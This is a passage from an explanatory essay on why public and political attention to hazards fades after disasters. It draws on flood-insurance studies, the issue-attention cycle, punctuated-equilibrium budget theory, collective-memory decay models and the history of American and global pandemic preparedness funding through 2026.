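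One of the choices resembles buying insurance. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble's average loss is 3.2 points, slightly more than the certain loss. Among students who had read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned the odds by pressing buttons.

Across the six problems, the typical student drew about 15 samples, roughly seven from each button. The chance of missing a 10% event seven times in a row is 0.9^7, or about 48%. In the insurance-like problem, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its odds implied gambled, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least that often. Recent draws also mattered more than early ones. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

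Researchers dispute how far this is a quirk of judgment. Fox and Hadar attributed the result to sampling error, arguing that the students weighed what they saw correctly but had seen too little. Barron and Ursino (2013), who describe this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even after allowing for sampling error.

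Even if people remembered every flood, their own experience would be an unreliable guide to the risk, because a few decades is a small sample. If the chance of a flood is 2% each year, the chance of living by a river for 25 years without one is 0.98^25, or about 60%. Most residents would therefore have seen no flood to worry them. The rest would have seen at least one, a yearly rate of 4% or more, and would worry too much if they relied on that alone.

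Bad experiences can also leave people cautious for too long. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. People repeat what went well and avoid what went badly, so someone put off by an early bad result never gets the later results that might have corrected the impression. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin, which found that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less.

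*On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* links the effect to cases where people learn only the results of the options they choose. A household by a river sees every quiet year whether or not it is insured, so its fear has many chances to fade. A family that moves uphill after a flood no longer sees those quiet years and may stay wary of rivers for life. This could help explain why, in the insurance records, households that made a small claim in their first year kept their policies longer than those with no claim, but those with very large claims dropped them sooner. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest that some of the households with very large claims had moved away. Others may have believed that a river that had just flooded would not flood again for a while.

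### Maps, chronicles and flood marks

Written records could in principle tell residents about floods they never saw. Czech chroniclers recorded the great floods, yet Fanta and colleagues think this did little to change where ordinary people built. They did not compare places with good records to places with none, so their data can't show whether they are right. The old records also lacked the detail a builder needs, so people founding a settlement may have known that the river could rise a long way without knowing which fields it would cover.

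American homeowners do have that detail. Towns display flood maps, and the law requires buyers to receive one. The maps have some influence, since similar houses sell for different prices inside and outside the mapped flood zone. Even so, insurance take-up rises after a flood and then falls again. In an article about his study, Gallagher contrasts this with research on how people reacted to a cluster of cancer cases that all occurred within three years. People seemed to take all of those cases into account, but homeowners had more trouble using floods spread over decades, even with a map that summarized them.

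Physical markers may preserve memory better, but the evidence is thin. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* identifies 16 floods in those two years, of which only one, the Magdalena Flood, survived in public memory, possibly because German towns put up many flood marks and plaques on the walls of well-known buildings after it. Nobody put up marks in Prague for the Candlemas Flood, which people later forgot. But towns may have chosen to mark the flood that already seemed most memorable, and people who remember a flood may still build in its path.

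Repeated reminders may help for as long as they continue. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which runs the insurance program, began a large advertising campaign in 2004. The typical new policy lasted about two years if it began before 2003, three to four years if it began between 2003 and 2006, and less than three years if it was from 2007. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues credit the campaign for the temporary improvement, though the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 were also reminders.

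Another approach is to make protection depend less on memory, as the Dutch have done with their flood-defence institutions since 1953. Carrier Management (2013) reports that Kunreuther, one of the researchers on the policy study, advocated multi-year flood insurance. He and his colleagues proposed contracts of three, five or ten years, attached to the property so that they would stay in force when the owner changed. Gallagher thinks that locking in the higher take-up after a flood would probably benefit homeowners, but cautions that some of the people who buy then live in places where the recent flood was little guide to their own risk. A ten-year contract would hold them to a decision they made in alarm.

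## The environment and nuclear power in American politics: how issues rise and fade

Homeowners can decide whether to insure against a flood, but protection from smog or a reactor accident depends mostly on laws and public agencies. Legislators can attend to only a few problems at a time, so anyone who wants money for inspections has to compete for their attention with crime, unemployment and other issues in the news. Political scientists still rely on two theories of how issues gain and lose this attention, one based on the American environmental movement and the other largely on civilian nuclear power.

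### Downs and the issue-attention cycle

In 1965 the pollster George Gallup showed Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should attend to. Air and water pollution came ninth, chosen by 17%, just behind highway safety. When he repeated the question in April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, pollution came second, chosen by 53%, three points behind crime, according to Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern*.

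The air and water had not changed nearly that fast. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, explained the gap with what he called the issue-attention cycle, in which a public problem gains and loses attention although nobody has solved it. The cycle has five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are already bad, often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
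2. Dramatic events, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, alarm the public. People become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly, partly because voters press politicians to claim that they can.
3. People gradually realize how much a solution would cost, including sacrifices by those who benefit from the cause. A great deal of smog, for example, comes from cars that millions of people want to drive.
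4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about a problem that threatens them, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage, interest revives only now and then. But agencies created during the surge usually survive, and the issue gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery.

Downs expected an issue to follow this course only if it had three characteristics to some degree. First, most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does. Second, the arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is, as when the riots stopped appearing on television every night.

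A catastrophe that has not happened yet fits these conditions even better than poverty, one of Downs's own examples. It hurts nobody, the risky activity still brings benefits, and there is nothing to film. Pollution fits less well because it reaches nearly everyone, so Downs expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most issues.

### Attention fell but support held up

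By one measure, public concern about pollution faded quite fast. Harris pollsters asked people to name the two or three biggest problems they wanted the president or Congress to deal with. Mentions of pollution dropped sharply after 1970, and by 1977 most people named the cost of living and unemployment instead.

However, when pollsters asked about pollution directly, they found more worry than before. The share of people who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976, and the share for water pollution rose from 40% to 67%. In 1977, 47% of Americans thought the government spent too little on the environment, and 11% thought it spent too much.

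Most people said they would pay to reduce pollution, which is a stronger sign of concern than calling it serious. In 1977, 68% preferred higher prices and taxes to more pollution, up from 60% in 1975. Support for reducing pollution was weaker when it meant giving up jobs or coal. Asked in 1977 to choose between greatly reducing pollution and expanding industry and jobs, 29% chose less pollution, 42% chose industry and jobs, and 18% said both were important. In another poll that summer, people favoured laxer air pollution laws by 48% to 41% if that meant more coal.

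*Linking Science and Technology to Society's Environmental Goals* (National Academies, 1996) credits Robert Cameron Mitchell with distinguishing salience, which is how much immediate personal interest people have in an issue, from strength of opinion, which is how far they see it as a national concern and want it solved. Downs's cycle describes salience, which can collapse while opinion stays strong. *Public Opinion on the Environment* (Resources) argued that Americans had agreed on the goal of a clean environment and left the means to their representatives. Few of them knew the arguments for or against the bill to renew Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Such support probably protects a popular law from repeal, but it does little to stop officials from enforcing the law less strictly, because hardly anyone would notice.

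The main institutions also outlasted the peak. President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970 and signed a much expanded Clean Air Act the same year (Peterson 2020). *US Environmental Policy and Politics from the 1960s to the 1990s* describes how the institutions that carried out these policies matured and expanded over the following decades, despite organized opposition in the 1980s and 1990s. But the Reagan administration cut the EPA's budget sharply in the early 1980s without abolishing the agency, so an agency's survival is weak evidence of continued vigilance.

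### Nuclear power and the end of a policy monopoly

According to Baumgartner and Jones's *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), Americans in 1955 were convinced that nuclear reactors would produce electricity "too cheap to meter", and two decades later they were equally convinced that nuclear power was dangerous. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* was the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), which uses three concepts to explain such reversals.

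A policy image is the way people understand and discuss a policy. A venue is a place where people can put an issue on the agenda or decide it, such as a congressional committee, a court, a regulator or a newspaper. A policy monopoly exists when a small group controls the venue that matters and a favourable image gives outsiders little reason to interfere.

*Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems* places the Atomic Energy Commission at the centre of the nuclear monopoly and dates its control of American nuclear policy to 1947–1974. The Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. Its allies were a joint committee of Congress and the companies that built and ran reactors. As long as most people associated reactors with cheap power and progress, few politicians had anything to gain by questioning them.

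Opponents could not win inside this group, so they raised doubts about radiation and reactor safety in licensing hearings, courts, state governments and other committees of Congress. Bad publicity gave more officials a reason to get involved, and their inquiries produced more bad publicity. In 1974 Congress broke up the Commission and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. After 1978, utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years.

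The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island came in March 1979, after reactor orders had stopped, so it cannot have started the collapse. Baumgartner and Jones's theory can explain this timing because it does not depend on an accident. But higher construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand are a serious rival explanation, since they would have put off some utilities even if reactors had stayed popular. The two explanations are hard to separate because tighter safety rules were one reason costs rose.

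A policy monopoly can support vigilance by protecting dull safety work from changes in public mood, but it can also weaken vigilance by shielding a hazard from scrutiny.

### Why budgets barely move and then jump

Baumgartner and Jones call the general pattern punctuated equilibrium, meaning long stability broken by short bursts of large change. They attribute it to limited attention, which makes governments under-react to most problems most of the time and then over-react to a few. If a growing hazard makes adequate protection about 2% more expensive each year, but legislators act only when the shortfall reaches 10%, the budget stays flat for four years and jumps by 10% in the fifth. Alarm may lead them to raise it by much more than 10%, in which case they go from spending too little to spending too much. Jones and Baumgartner (2006), in *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, also stress institutional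 friction, which includes the votes and vetoes a proposal must get past before it changes anything.

The theory predicts more tiny and more huge yearly budget changes than a normal distribution, or bell curve, would contain. The changes would roughly follow a bell curve if governments responded in proportion to many independent signals. If governments ignore most signals and then react abruptly, the distribution should have a sharp central peak of tiny changes and fat tails of huge ones.

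Kurtosis is a common measure of this shape. If x is a yearly change and m is the average change,

kurtosis = [average of (x − m)^4] / [average of (x − m)^2]^2.

The fourth power gives large changes a great deal of weight. In this invented example, two agencies have budgets that vary equally over 50 years by the usual measure, the average squared change:

| | Steady agency | Punctuated agency |
|---|---|---|
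| Yearly changes | +2% in 25 years, −2% in 25 years | 0% in 48 years, +10% once, −10% once |
| Average squared change | 4 | 4 |
| Average fourth power | 16 | 400 |
| Kurtosis | 16/16 = 1 | 400/16 = 25 |

Yearly changes in environmental coverage in the Dutch newspaper *NRC* had an excess kurtosis of 2.90 (kurtosis minus 3, so that a normal distribution scores zero). *Political Attention to Environmental Issues* (Breeman, Timmermans and de Vries, 2009) describes the distribution as somewhat peaked.

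*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found this pattern in many Western democracies, both parliamentary and presidential, where most budget changes were small and a few were very large. The distribution of changes had the same general shape across countries and institutions, but its parameters differed. In most countries, increases were more punctuated than cuts, which suggests that large, sudden increases are more common than large, sudden cuts. This finding averages over all kinds of spending, so budgets for health emergencies may behave differently.

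Jones and colleagues described the changes with a power law, in which the chance of a change larger than x is proportional to x raised to a negative power. Poliscidata's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* reports that two of them, Breunig and Jones, later joined Fatke in warning that researchers had often tested such claims too loosely. A power law forms a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, but other distributions can look almost straight too. Budget changes could have fat tails without following an exact power law.

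Fat tails also do not prove that anyone overreacted. Wars and recessions are large shocks, so a government that responded in proportion to them would also make a few very large changes. *Explaining Punctuations* (2013) uses American federal and state data to examine how much of the pattern each possible cause can explain. Researchers need an independent estimate of what the problem required before they can call a jump excessive, just as they need an estimate of the hazard before they can diagnose complacency.

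### Focusing events and policy windows

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied what he called focusing events. These are sudden, uncommon and harmful, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. They can break a policy monopoly faster than years of argument can, but their effect depends on how people interpret them.

Breeman and colleagues give an example of this from the Netherlands, where coverage of climate change followed drama and familiar faces more closely than importance. Al Gore's film about global warming, *An Inconvenient Truth*, hardly affected Dutch coverage when it opened in the United States or played at Cannes. Coverage rose sharply only after the Dutch premiere. The newspaper they studied also gave more space to United Nations climate meetings in Bonn and The Hague than to the more ambitious ones in Rio de Janeiro and Kyoto, because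 a former Dutch minister chaired the meetings in Bonn and The Hague.

*High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* (Guber, 2020) says 2007 was also "a very good year" for American climate activists, who had been pressing the issue for nearly two decades. In the Netherlands, the surge was already fading by early 2009. The economy had turned down and polls showed less concern about the environment, although experts' climate warnings had become more urgent.

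Even a surge this short can matter if somebody is ready to use it. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon called such an opportunity a policy window. It opens when people recognize a problem, a workable proposal exists and the political mood is favourable, and it usually closes soon. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Lawmakers could move quickly because they already had proposals from the years when few people were interested.

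Political ambition also helps issues rise. *The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution* notes that politicians who want to be president tend to take up prominent issues that promise broad, visible benefits. They have less reason to focus on the inspections an agency must carry out ten years later.

### A formula for fading attention

None of these theories says how fast attention falls. Candia and colleagues proposed a formula for it in 2019, which *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) describes. They used yearly data on citations of papers and patents, and on online attention to songs, films and biographies. In every case the decay fitted the sum of two exponentials:

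S(t) = C₁e^(−αt) + C₂e^(−βt).

Here S(t) is the attention left after time t, C₁ and C₂ are the sizes of its two parts, and α and β are the rates at which they shrink. The part that shrinks faster comes from communicative memory, which people maintain by talking, and the slower part comes from cultural memory, which they keep in records.

*The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity* (2020) explains the same model in terms of flows between the two. N is the total attention at the start, p is the rate at which communicative memory fades to nothing, r is the rate at which it passes into cultural memory, and q is the rate at which cultural memory fades. If all the attention starts in communicative memory, then

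S(t) = N / (p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + re^(−qt)].

With N = 100 and yearly rates of p = 0.45, r = 0.05 and q = 0.02, chosen only for illustration, attention falls to about 65 after one year, 17 after five and 7 after twenty. A single exponential fitted to the first five years would give less than 0.1 after twenty. Moving a little more of the initial attention into cultural memory therefore makes a large difference later, but little in the first year.

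In the news the early decline takes weeks. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) tracked mentions of public figures for 400 days after they died, and fitted a different curve,

S(t) = at^(−b) + c,

in which c is a constant level of cultural memory and the rest is communicative memory. The estimate of b was 1.34 for news, so by the tenth day the communicative part had fallen to about 5% of its first-day level. It dropped below the constant part after 14 days in the news and 18 on Twitter.

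Neither curve is based on data about hazards. Flood insurance coverage in the United States took about nine years to return to its earlier level after a flood, far longer than a celebrity's death stays in the news, partly because a policy lasts a year at a time whether or not its owner is thinking about floods. Attention and protection can decline at very different speeds, so the volume of news stories is a poor guide to how many inspectors are still at work.

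### What survives the peak

Downs agrees with Baumgartner and Jones that intense attention is brief, but they differ over how much it leaves behind. Downs expected new programmes to survive, though with less money than the problem needed. Baumgartner and Jones think the institutions it creates matter more, because they keep making policy after the public has lost interest. Breeman and colleagues agree with Baumgartner and Jones about the environment, and suggest that Downs exaggerated how far politicians follow the public mood.

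Downs may have been too optimistic about how long some institutions would last. His example of an institution that had outlasted public interest in the problem it was created to address was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up in the 1960s for the War on Poverty. Congress replaced the office with another agency in 1975 and abolished that agency in 1981, although some of the office's programmes, such as Head Start for young children, continued elsewhere.

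Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) looked for the cycle in 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an agency or office. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes. In the five areas where the paper compared the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. This supports Downs's view that an issue does not return to where it started.

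The 66% probably overstates the effect, because the "1930s" in the data cover less than seven years and the "1970s" run to mid-1982. Per year, changes in defence, international affairs and welfare were still more frequent after the peak than before, but changes in transport fell from about 2.2 to 1.8. Replacing an agency also doesn't necessarily protect the public, and some of these changes only corrected mistakes made in the initial rush.

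Dutch environmental laws give clearer evidence that policy can continue without much public attention. Breeman and colleagues found that the environment's share of new legislation grew while the government mentioned it less in its speeches and plans. Much of this legislation came from the European Union, including a set of directives that the Dutch government accepted in 2007. The EU may therefore have helped keep the subject on the agenda, and a country without such an outside body might have let it drop.

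Other evidence casts doubt on a regular cycle. In Peters and Hogwood's figures, natural resources had two peaks, forty years apart, and education never declined before the data ended. They also point out that wars and energy crises do not fade just because the public is bored with them. Downs set no length for any stage, so almost any rise and fall can count as a cycle. His own example was the environment, and observers disagree about when its first cycle ended. According to the Resources article on 1970s polls, the environment had received little prominent coverage since 1972 apart from the occasional oil spill, while the environmental scientist Donella Meadows thought the media had kept up the excitement for almost a decade after Earth Day.

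## Pandemic preparedness: money after outbreaks and between them

A few weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans. In January 2002 President Bush signed a $2.9 billion appropriation to counter bioterrorism. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes the "brief surge of laboratory spending" that followed, as laboratories hired staff, upgraded equipment and moved to round-the-clock service.

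Congress has since approved emergency money for influenza, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19, and health officials call the pattern the panic-neglect cycle. In 2017 a working group set up with the World Bank's support titled its report *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*. In 2026 Victor Dzau, president of the National Academy of Medicine, titled his commentary on a new Ebola outbreak *Panic, Neglect, Repeat*. The phrase describes the emergency money well, but the ordinary yearly budgets have instead lost value slowly over two decades.

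### American preparedness money since 2001

Two programmes in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) are the main federal sources of money for preparing American states and hospitals between emergencies. The larger, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives grants to state and local health departments for laboratories, disease surveillance and exercises. The smaller helps hospitals, ambulance services and other providers plan together for disasters.

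In the table below, the state figures for 2002 to 2009 come from CDC's *Public Health Preparedness*. Most later ones come from Trust for America's Health (2024), an advocacy group that wants Congress to raise the state grants to $1 billion. The 2013 figure, from CDC's *FY2013 PHEP Funding* (2013), shows awards, which run lower than appropriations. In 2024, for example, CDC awarded $654 million of a $735 million budget line. The conversion to 2024 prices uses the consumer price index.

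| Fiscal year | State and local line ($ million) | In 2024 prices | Hospital line ($ million) | In 2024 prices | Emergency laws since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 940 | 1,640 | – | – | $2.9 billion against bioterrorism (January 2002) |
| 2003 | 1,039 | 1,770 | 515 | 880 | – |
| 2006 | 823 | 1,280 | – | – | About $6.1 billion for pandemic influenza (December 2005 and June 2006) |
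| 2009 | 747 | 1,090 | – | – | About $7.7 billion for H1N1 influenza (June 2009) |
| 2013 | 584 (awards) | 790 | 332 (awards) | 450 | – |
| 2017 | about 650 | 830 | 256 | 330 | $5.4 billion for Ebola (December 2014), $1.1 billion for Zika (September 2016) |
| 2022 | 715 | 770 | 296 | 320 | Several COVID-19 laws from March 2020, the largest worth about $2 trillion |
| 2024 | 735 | 735 | 305 | 305 | – |
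| 2026 | 735 | – | 307 | – | – |

After inflation, the state line lost almost 60% of its value between 2003 and 2024, and the hospital line lost nearly two-thirds. Part of the 2003 peak was a one-off $100 million for smallpox. The hospital line was down to $255.5 million in 2017, according to Trust for America's Health's *Hospital Preparedness Program (ASPR)* (2018), and has since risen slightly before inflation. In many of these years Congress roughly repeated the previous year's figure. At 3% inflation, a frozen budget loses a quarter of its value in ten years.

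Emergency money also hid part of the early decline. An earlier CDC report, also called *Public Health Preparedness*, lists the grants that states and cities received, including supplements for smallpox in 2003 and for pandemic influenza from 2005 to 2007. The total rose from $918 million in 2002 to a record $991 million in 2006. Without the supplements, it fell to $766 million in 2006 and $722 million in 2007.

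### What collapsed and what only eroded

Most of the programmes that collapsed were ones Congress had built or expanded with emergency money. In 2021 it gave CDC's programme for sequencing pathogen genes over $1.7 billion, about 42 times the programme's usual yearly budget of $40 million. That money ran out in 2024. CDC spent more than $500 million on a national system for detecting viruses in wastewater, and the 2025 budget proposal included $20 million to keep a smaller version going.

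The federal public health emergency for COVID-19 ended in May 2023. In June, as part of a deal to raise the government's borrowing limit, Congress took back about $13.2 billion in unspent emergency funds. Health officials had hoped to use some of that money for lasting improvements.

The earlier surges were about as short. The budget line for states peaked in 2003 and was 21% lower three years later. The influenza supplements lasted three budgets. CDC (2010) announced $698 million in state and local awards in the year after H1N1 appeared, and by 2013 the figure had fallen by 16%. Three years is a rough guide at best, because general spending cuts after the 2008 recession account for some of the decline after H1N1, but it is well short of the nine years for flood insurance. Zika barely produced a funding surge of its own. President Obama asked for $1.9 billion in February 2016, and while Congress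 argued until September, his officials paid for the early response largely with money left over from Ebola.

Each surge in funding had some lasting benefit. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* reports that nearly all American health departments could mobilize staff for an emergency and distribute medicines, which was not true before 2001. It also reports that local health departments had lost more than 51,000 jobs since 2008.

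Nobody knows how much protection the country lost as the grants shrank. HHS lists 15 capabilities that a prepared public health system should have, such as laboratory testing, and four more for health care. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that HHS does not collect information on whether states have these capabilities. Health departments may have become more efficient, or they may have stopped doing work that won't be missed until the next pandemic.

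### New global bodies with little money

After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, the US National Academy of Medicine set up a commission that proposed spending $4.5 billion a year worldwide on preventing pandemics. Governments and donors mostly responded by creating organizations. The World Health Organization (WHO) gained an emergencies programme and a contingency fund, and the new Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) began funding vaccines that had little commercial market.

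COVID-19 led to another round of funding. In 2022 the World Bank opened the Pandemic Fund, which gives grants to poorer countries for laboratories, surveillance and staff. WHO and the Bank had estimated that such work needed another $10.5 billion a year from international donors. The fund raised about $2 billion in its first two years, roughly a tenth of the $21 billion needed over two years by that estimate.

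WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its hardest part, an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies make from them. Countries cannot ratify the agreement until they settle the annex. They had still not finished it a year later, when *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) urged them to do so. The report came from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank had created in 2018 to check on the world's preparations. The board concluded that the world was no safer than a decade earlier. Vaccines for mpox had taken almost two years to reach the poor countries that needed them, compared with 17 months for COVID-19. The board's mandate was ending in 2026, and it wanted governments to set up a permanent monitor. It also wanted them to agree a strong United Nations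 declaration on pandemics that year, with a meeting due in September.

As the board published its findings, Ebola was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By 24 May 2026 officials believed it had caused more than 1,000 cases and over 100 deaths. Existing tests had missed the virus because it belonged to a rare strain, Bundibugyo, which also had no vaccine. Dzau blamed weak political will for the lack of preparation. The earlier panic had produced a vaccine for the more common Zaire strain, but the work had not extended to the next most likely strains. Even with that vaccine, the outbreak that began in Congo in 2018 took nearly two years to end.

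### Why the money does not last

Congress sets most preparedness budgets one year at a time, but a health department needs years to train an epidemiologist or build a working relationship with local hospitals. Emergency funding is larger but even less suited to this work. A department with a two-year grant can buy equipment and hire temporary staff, but has to let the staff go when the grant ends. *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* describes how hospitals' resilience rises briefly and then steadily declines as a result. Restrictions on how emergency money can be spent add to the problem. When mpox arrived in the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic, clinics could not easily use COVID-19 money to vaccinate people against it.

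Legislators could fix this by moving money from emergency to ordinary budgets, but voters give them little reason to. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending on natural disasters with county results in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief. They detected no gain from preparedness spending, although they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of later damage.

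If that estimate is even roughly right, politicians are passing up a very good investment because relief wins more votes. The study covers storms, floods and similar disasters, so the $15 figure may not hold for pandemics, where a single event can dwarf all the others and there are too few cases to average. The result about votes probably applies better to pandemics, because families know who sent them a relief payment but don't notice when a laboratory's early detection keeps them from catching a disease.

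This is the preparedness paradox: successful prevention makes the danger look smaller than it was, and so makes the prevention look unnecessary. Let p be the yearly chance of a serious outbreak if nobody prepares, and let e be the share of outbreaks that preparation stops. The public then sees outbreaks at a yearly rate of

p × (1 − e).

Suppose one country faces a 10% chance of a serious outbreak each year, and its preparation prevents 90% of them. Another faces a 1% chance, and its preparation prevents none. Both would have one serious outbreak a century on average, so their records would look identical. Cutting the preparedness budget would multiply the risk by ten in the first country, but in the second it would save money without raising the risk.

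People can see what protection does by comparing places that have more of it with places that have less. *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) reports 2,285 confirmed measles cases in the United States in 2025, the most since 1991, mainly in communities where few people were vaccinated. People cannot make such a comparison for a pandemic that has not happened yet.

Officials can also use the paradox to excuse any precaution that turned out not to matter. In 2009, H1N1 proved milder than governments had feared, and much of the American vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. The vaccine therefore cannot explain why the pandemic was mild, and critics who said governments had overestimated the danger had a point.

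### Cuts that officials argued for

The American cuts of 2025 and 2026 came during a run of alarming events, so neglect does not explain them. The country had its most severe influenza season in nearly a decade, its first known death from H5N1 bird flu, and the measles outbreaks. In March 2025 HHS announced that it would take back about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants that CDC managed. Courts blocked the cancellations in the states that sued. The administration then proposed cutting CDC's budget by about half and ending the hospital programme.

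Congress rejected most of this. The law that President Trump signed in February 2026 kept the state and hospital grants at about the same level as before. For twenty years, Congress had let the grants lose value by repeating the previous year's figure, but this time doing so protected them.

But approving a budget does not guarantee that an agency keeps its staff or that grants arrive on time. CDC lost about 28% of its staff between late 2024 and May 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026), while its funding stayed essentially flat. Some of the money that Congress approved was also slow to arrive. AVAC (2026), an HIV prevention advocacy group that was itself suing over foreign aid, reported that four states had sued the administration for withholding $600 million in public health grants.

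*Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?*, in The Straits Times, lists other changes. The White House left its pandemic office empty, the government dismantled its foreign aid agency, and the US left WHO in January 2026. HHS also cancelled 22 contracts worth nearly $500 million for vaccines that use messenger RNA, the technology behind the most effective COVID-19 vaccines.

The administration disputes that any of this has weakened the country. A White House spokesman pointed to the aid and equipment it had sent for the 2026 Ebola outbreak, the American citizens it had flown out and its restrictions on travel. The administration says that WHO mishandled COVID-19 and gave in to political pressure from its members. HHS defended cancelling the grants by saying that the pandemic was over. Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the health secretary, said the science did not support messenger RNA vaccines for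 respiratory diseases, but the performance of the COVID-19 vaccines contradicts this.

The argument about the hospital programme deserves more weight. E&E News' *Hospitals use this program to evacuate in disasters* reports that the budget request called the programme "wasteful and unfocused" and said that states should design and pay for their own. Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful* (2025) reports that officials in both Republican-led and Democratic-led states replied that they could not readily replace the money. GAO's audit partly supports the criticism, since HHS cannot show which capabilities the grants have bought. But GAO recommended measuring the capabilities and coordinating the two programmes better.

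Neglect and deliberate reversal need different remedies. The hospital programme shrank for years without anyone having to argue that it was useless, and a reminder of the last pandemic might have helped it. In 2025 officials and many voters remembered the last pandemic well but drew different lessons from it. In surveys by the health research group KFF, the share of Americans who trusted CDC for information fell from 85% in March 2020 to 63% in 2023 and 47% in January 2026. Some had found the rules too burdensome or thought the authorities had overreacted, for example by keeping schools closed. More publicity about COVID-19 would probably not persuade them.

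### Would a sensible government spend less?

Some of the decline might be reasonable even without any backlash. *Rational Policy Over Panic* (2024), from the University of Leeds's REPPARE project, argues that WHO, the World Bank and the G20 claimed a fast-growing risk of pandemics on weak evidence. Modern tests detect small outbreaks that doctors would once have missed, so part of the recorded increase reflects better detection. The report also questions estimates of the cost of preparedness, and warns that the spending could draw money away from malaria and tuberculosis, which kill large numbers of people every year.

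Their point about detection is sound, and anyone who asks for billions should be able to defend the risk estimate behind the request. But preparedness can be worth paying for even if the risk is not growing. Suppose another pandemic would cost the world $14 trillion, about as much as the lost output the International Monetary Fund projected from COVID-19. If the chance is 1% a year, the expected loss is $140 billion a year, and an extra $10.5 billion a year of preparedness pays for itself if it reduces that loss by 7.5%. If the chance is only 0.2% a year, the spending has to reduce the loss by 37.5% to break even.

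The case for spending on preparedness depends at least as much on how well preparedness works as on how likely pandemics are, and the evidence on how well it works is poor. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the best-prepared country in the world, but the United States then had one of the worst COVID-19 death rates among rich countries.

The critics' argument supports lower spending in general, but it does not explain why spending jumps after each outbreak and then falls. A government with a settled view of the risk, whether low or high, would not keep voting billions when a new virus appears and then let its grants lose half their value before the next one.

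### Attempts to keep the money steady

One proposed remedy is surge finance, money that governments set aside before an outbreak so that they can spend it without waiting for a vote. The World Bank tried a version in 2017 by selling bonds whose buyers would lose some of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The conditions were so strict that the bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in Congo in 2018. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in the spring of 2020, after the virus had spread around the world. The Bank did not renew them. The United States has a simpler reserve that the CDC can draw on at once, but it is small, and Congress cut it by $10 million in 2024. A larger reserve would have helped with Zika, though it would not pay for permanent staff.

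Several American health groups want Congress to create a special budget category, Health Defense Operations, that would exempt preparedness programmes from general spending limits. Trust for America's Health was still asking for it in September 2026. Preparedness would no longer have to compete with other programmes for money under those limits, but Congress would still have to approve its funding every year. President Biden's budget for 2025 went further by proposing $6.1 billion for CDC that would not have depended on yearly votes, but Congress did not pass the proposal.

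The Prevention and Public Health Fund suggests what might have happened if it had. Congress created the fund in 2010 and wrote its yearly payments into law, with a rise to $2 billion by 2015. From 2013 onwards lawmakers repeatedly took money from it to pay for other things. Under current law it will reach $2 billion only in 2030, and it is on course to lose $12.95 billion of the roughly $33 billion that the original law promised for 2013 to 2029. The administration's budget request for 2027 would abolish it. Writing the payments into law did help, since the fund still provided 13% of CDC's budget in 2024. But the law was easy to amend, and a large pot of money for prevention was a convenient place to find savings. (The Dutch have protected their flood-defence money more firmly since 1953.)

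Health departments can also make preparedness more visible by using their emergency systems every year. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026) describes how Washington state used its federal grant to plan and practise distributing medical supplies. In the 2023 wildfire season, the state used that system to get air cleaners to local agencies within 24 hours of an order. Voters can see a benefit like that, and staff get practice that no exercise quite matches. The risk is that a department comes to focus on the emergencies it faces every summer and ends up short of the laboratory capacity that a pandemic would require.

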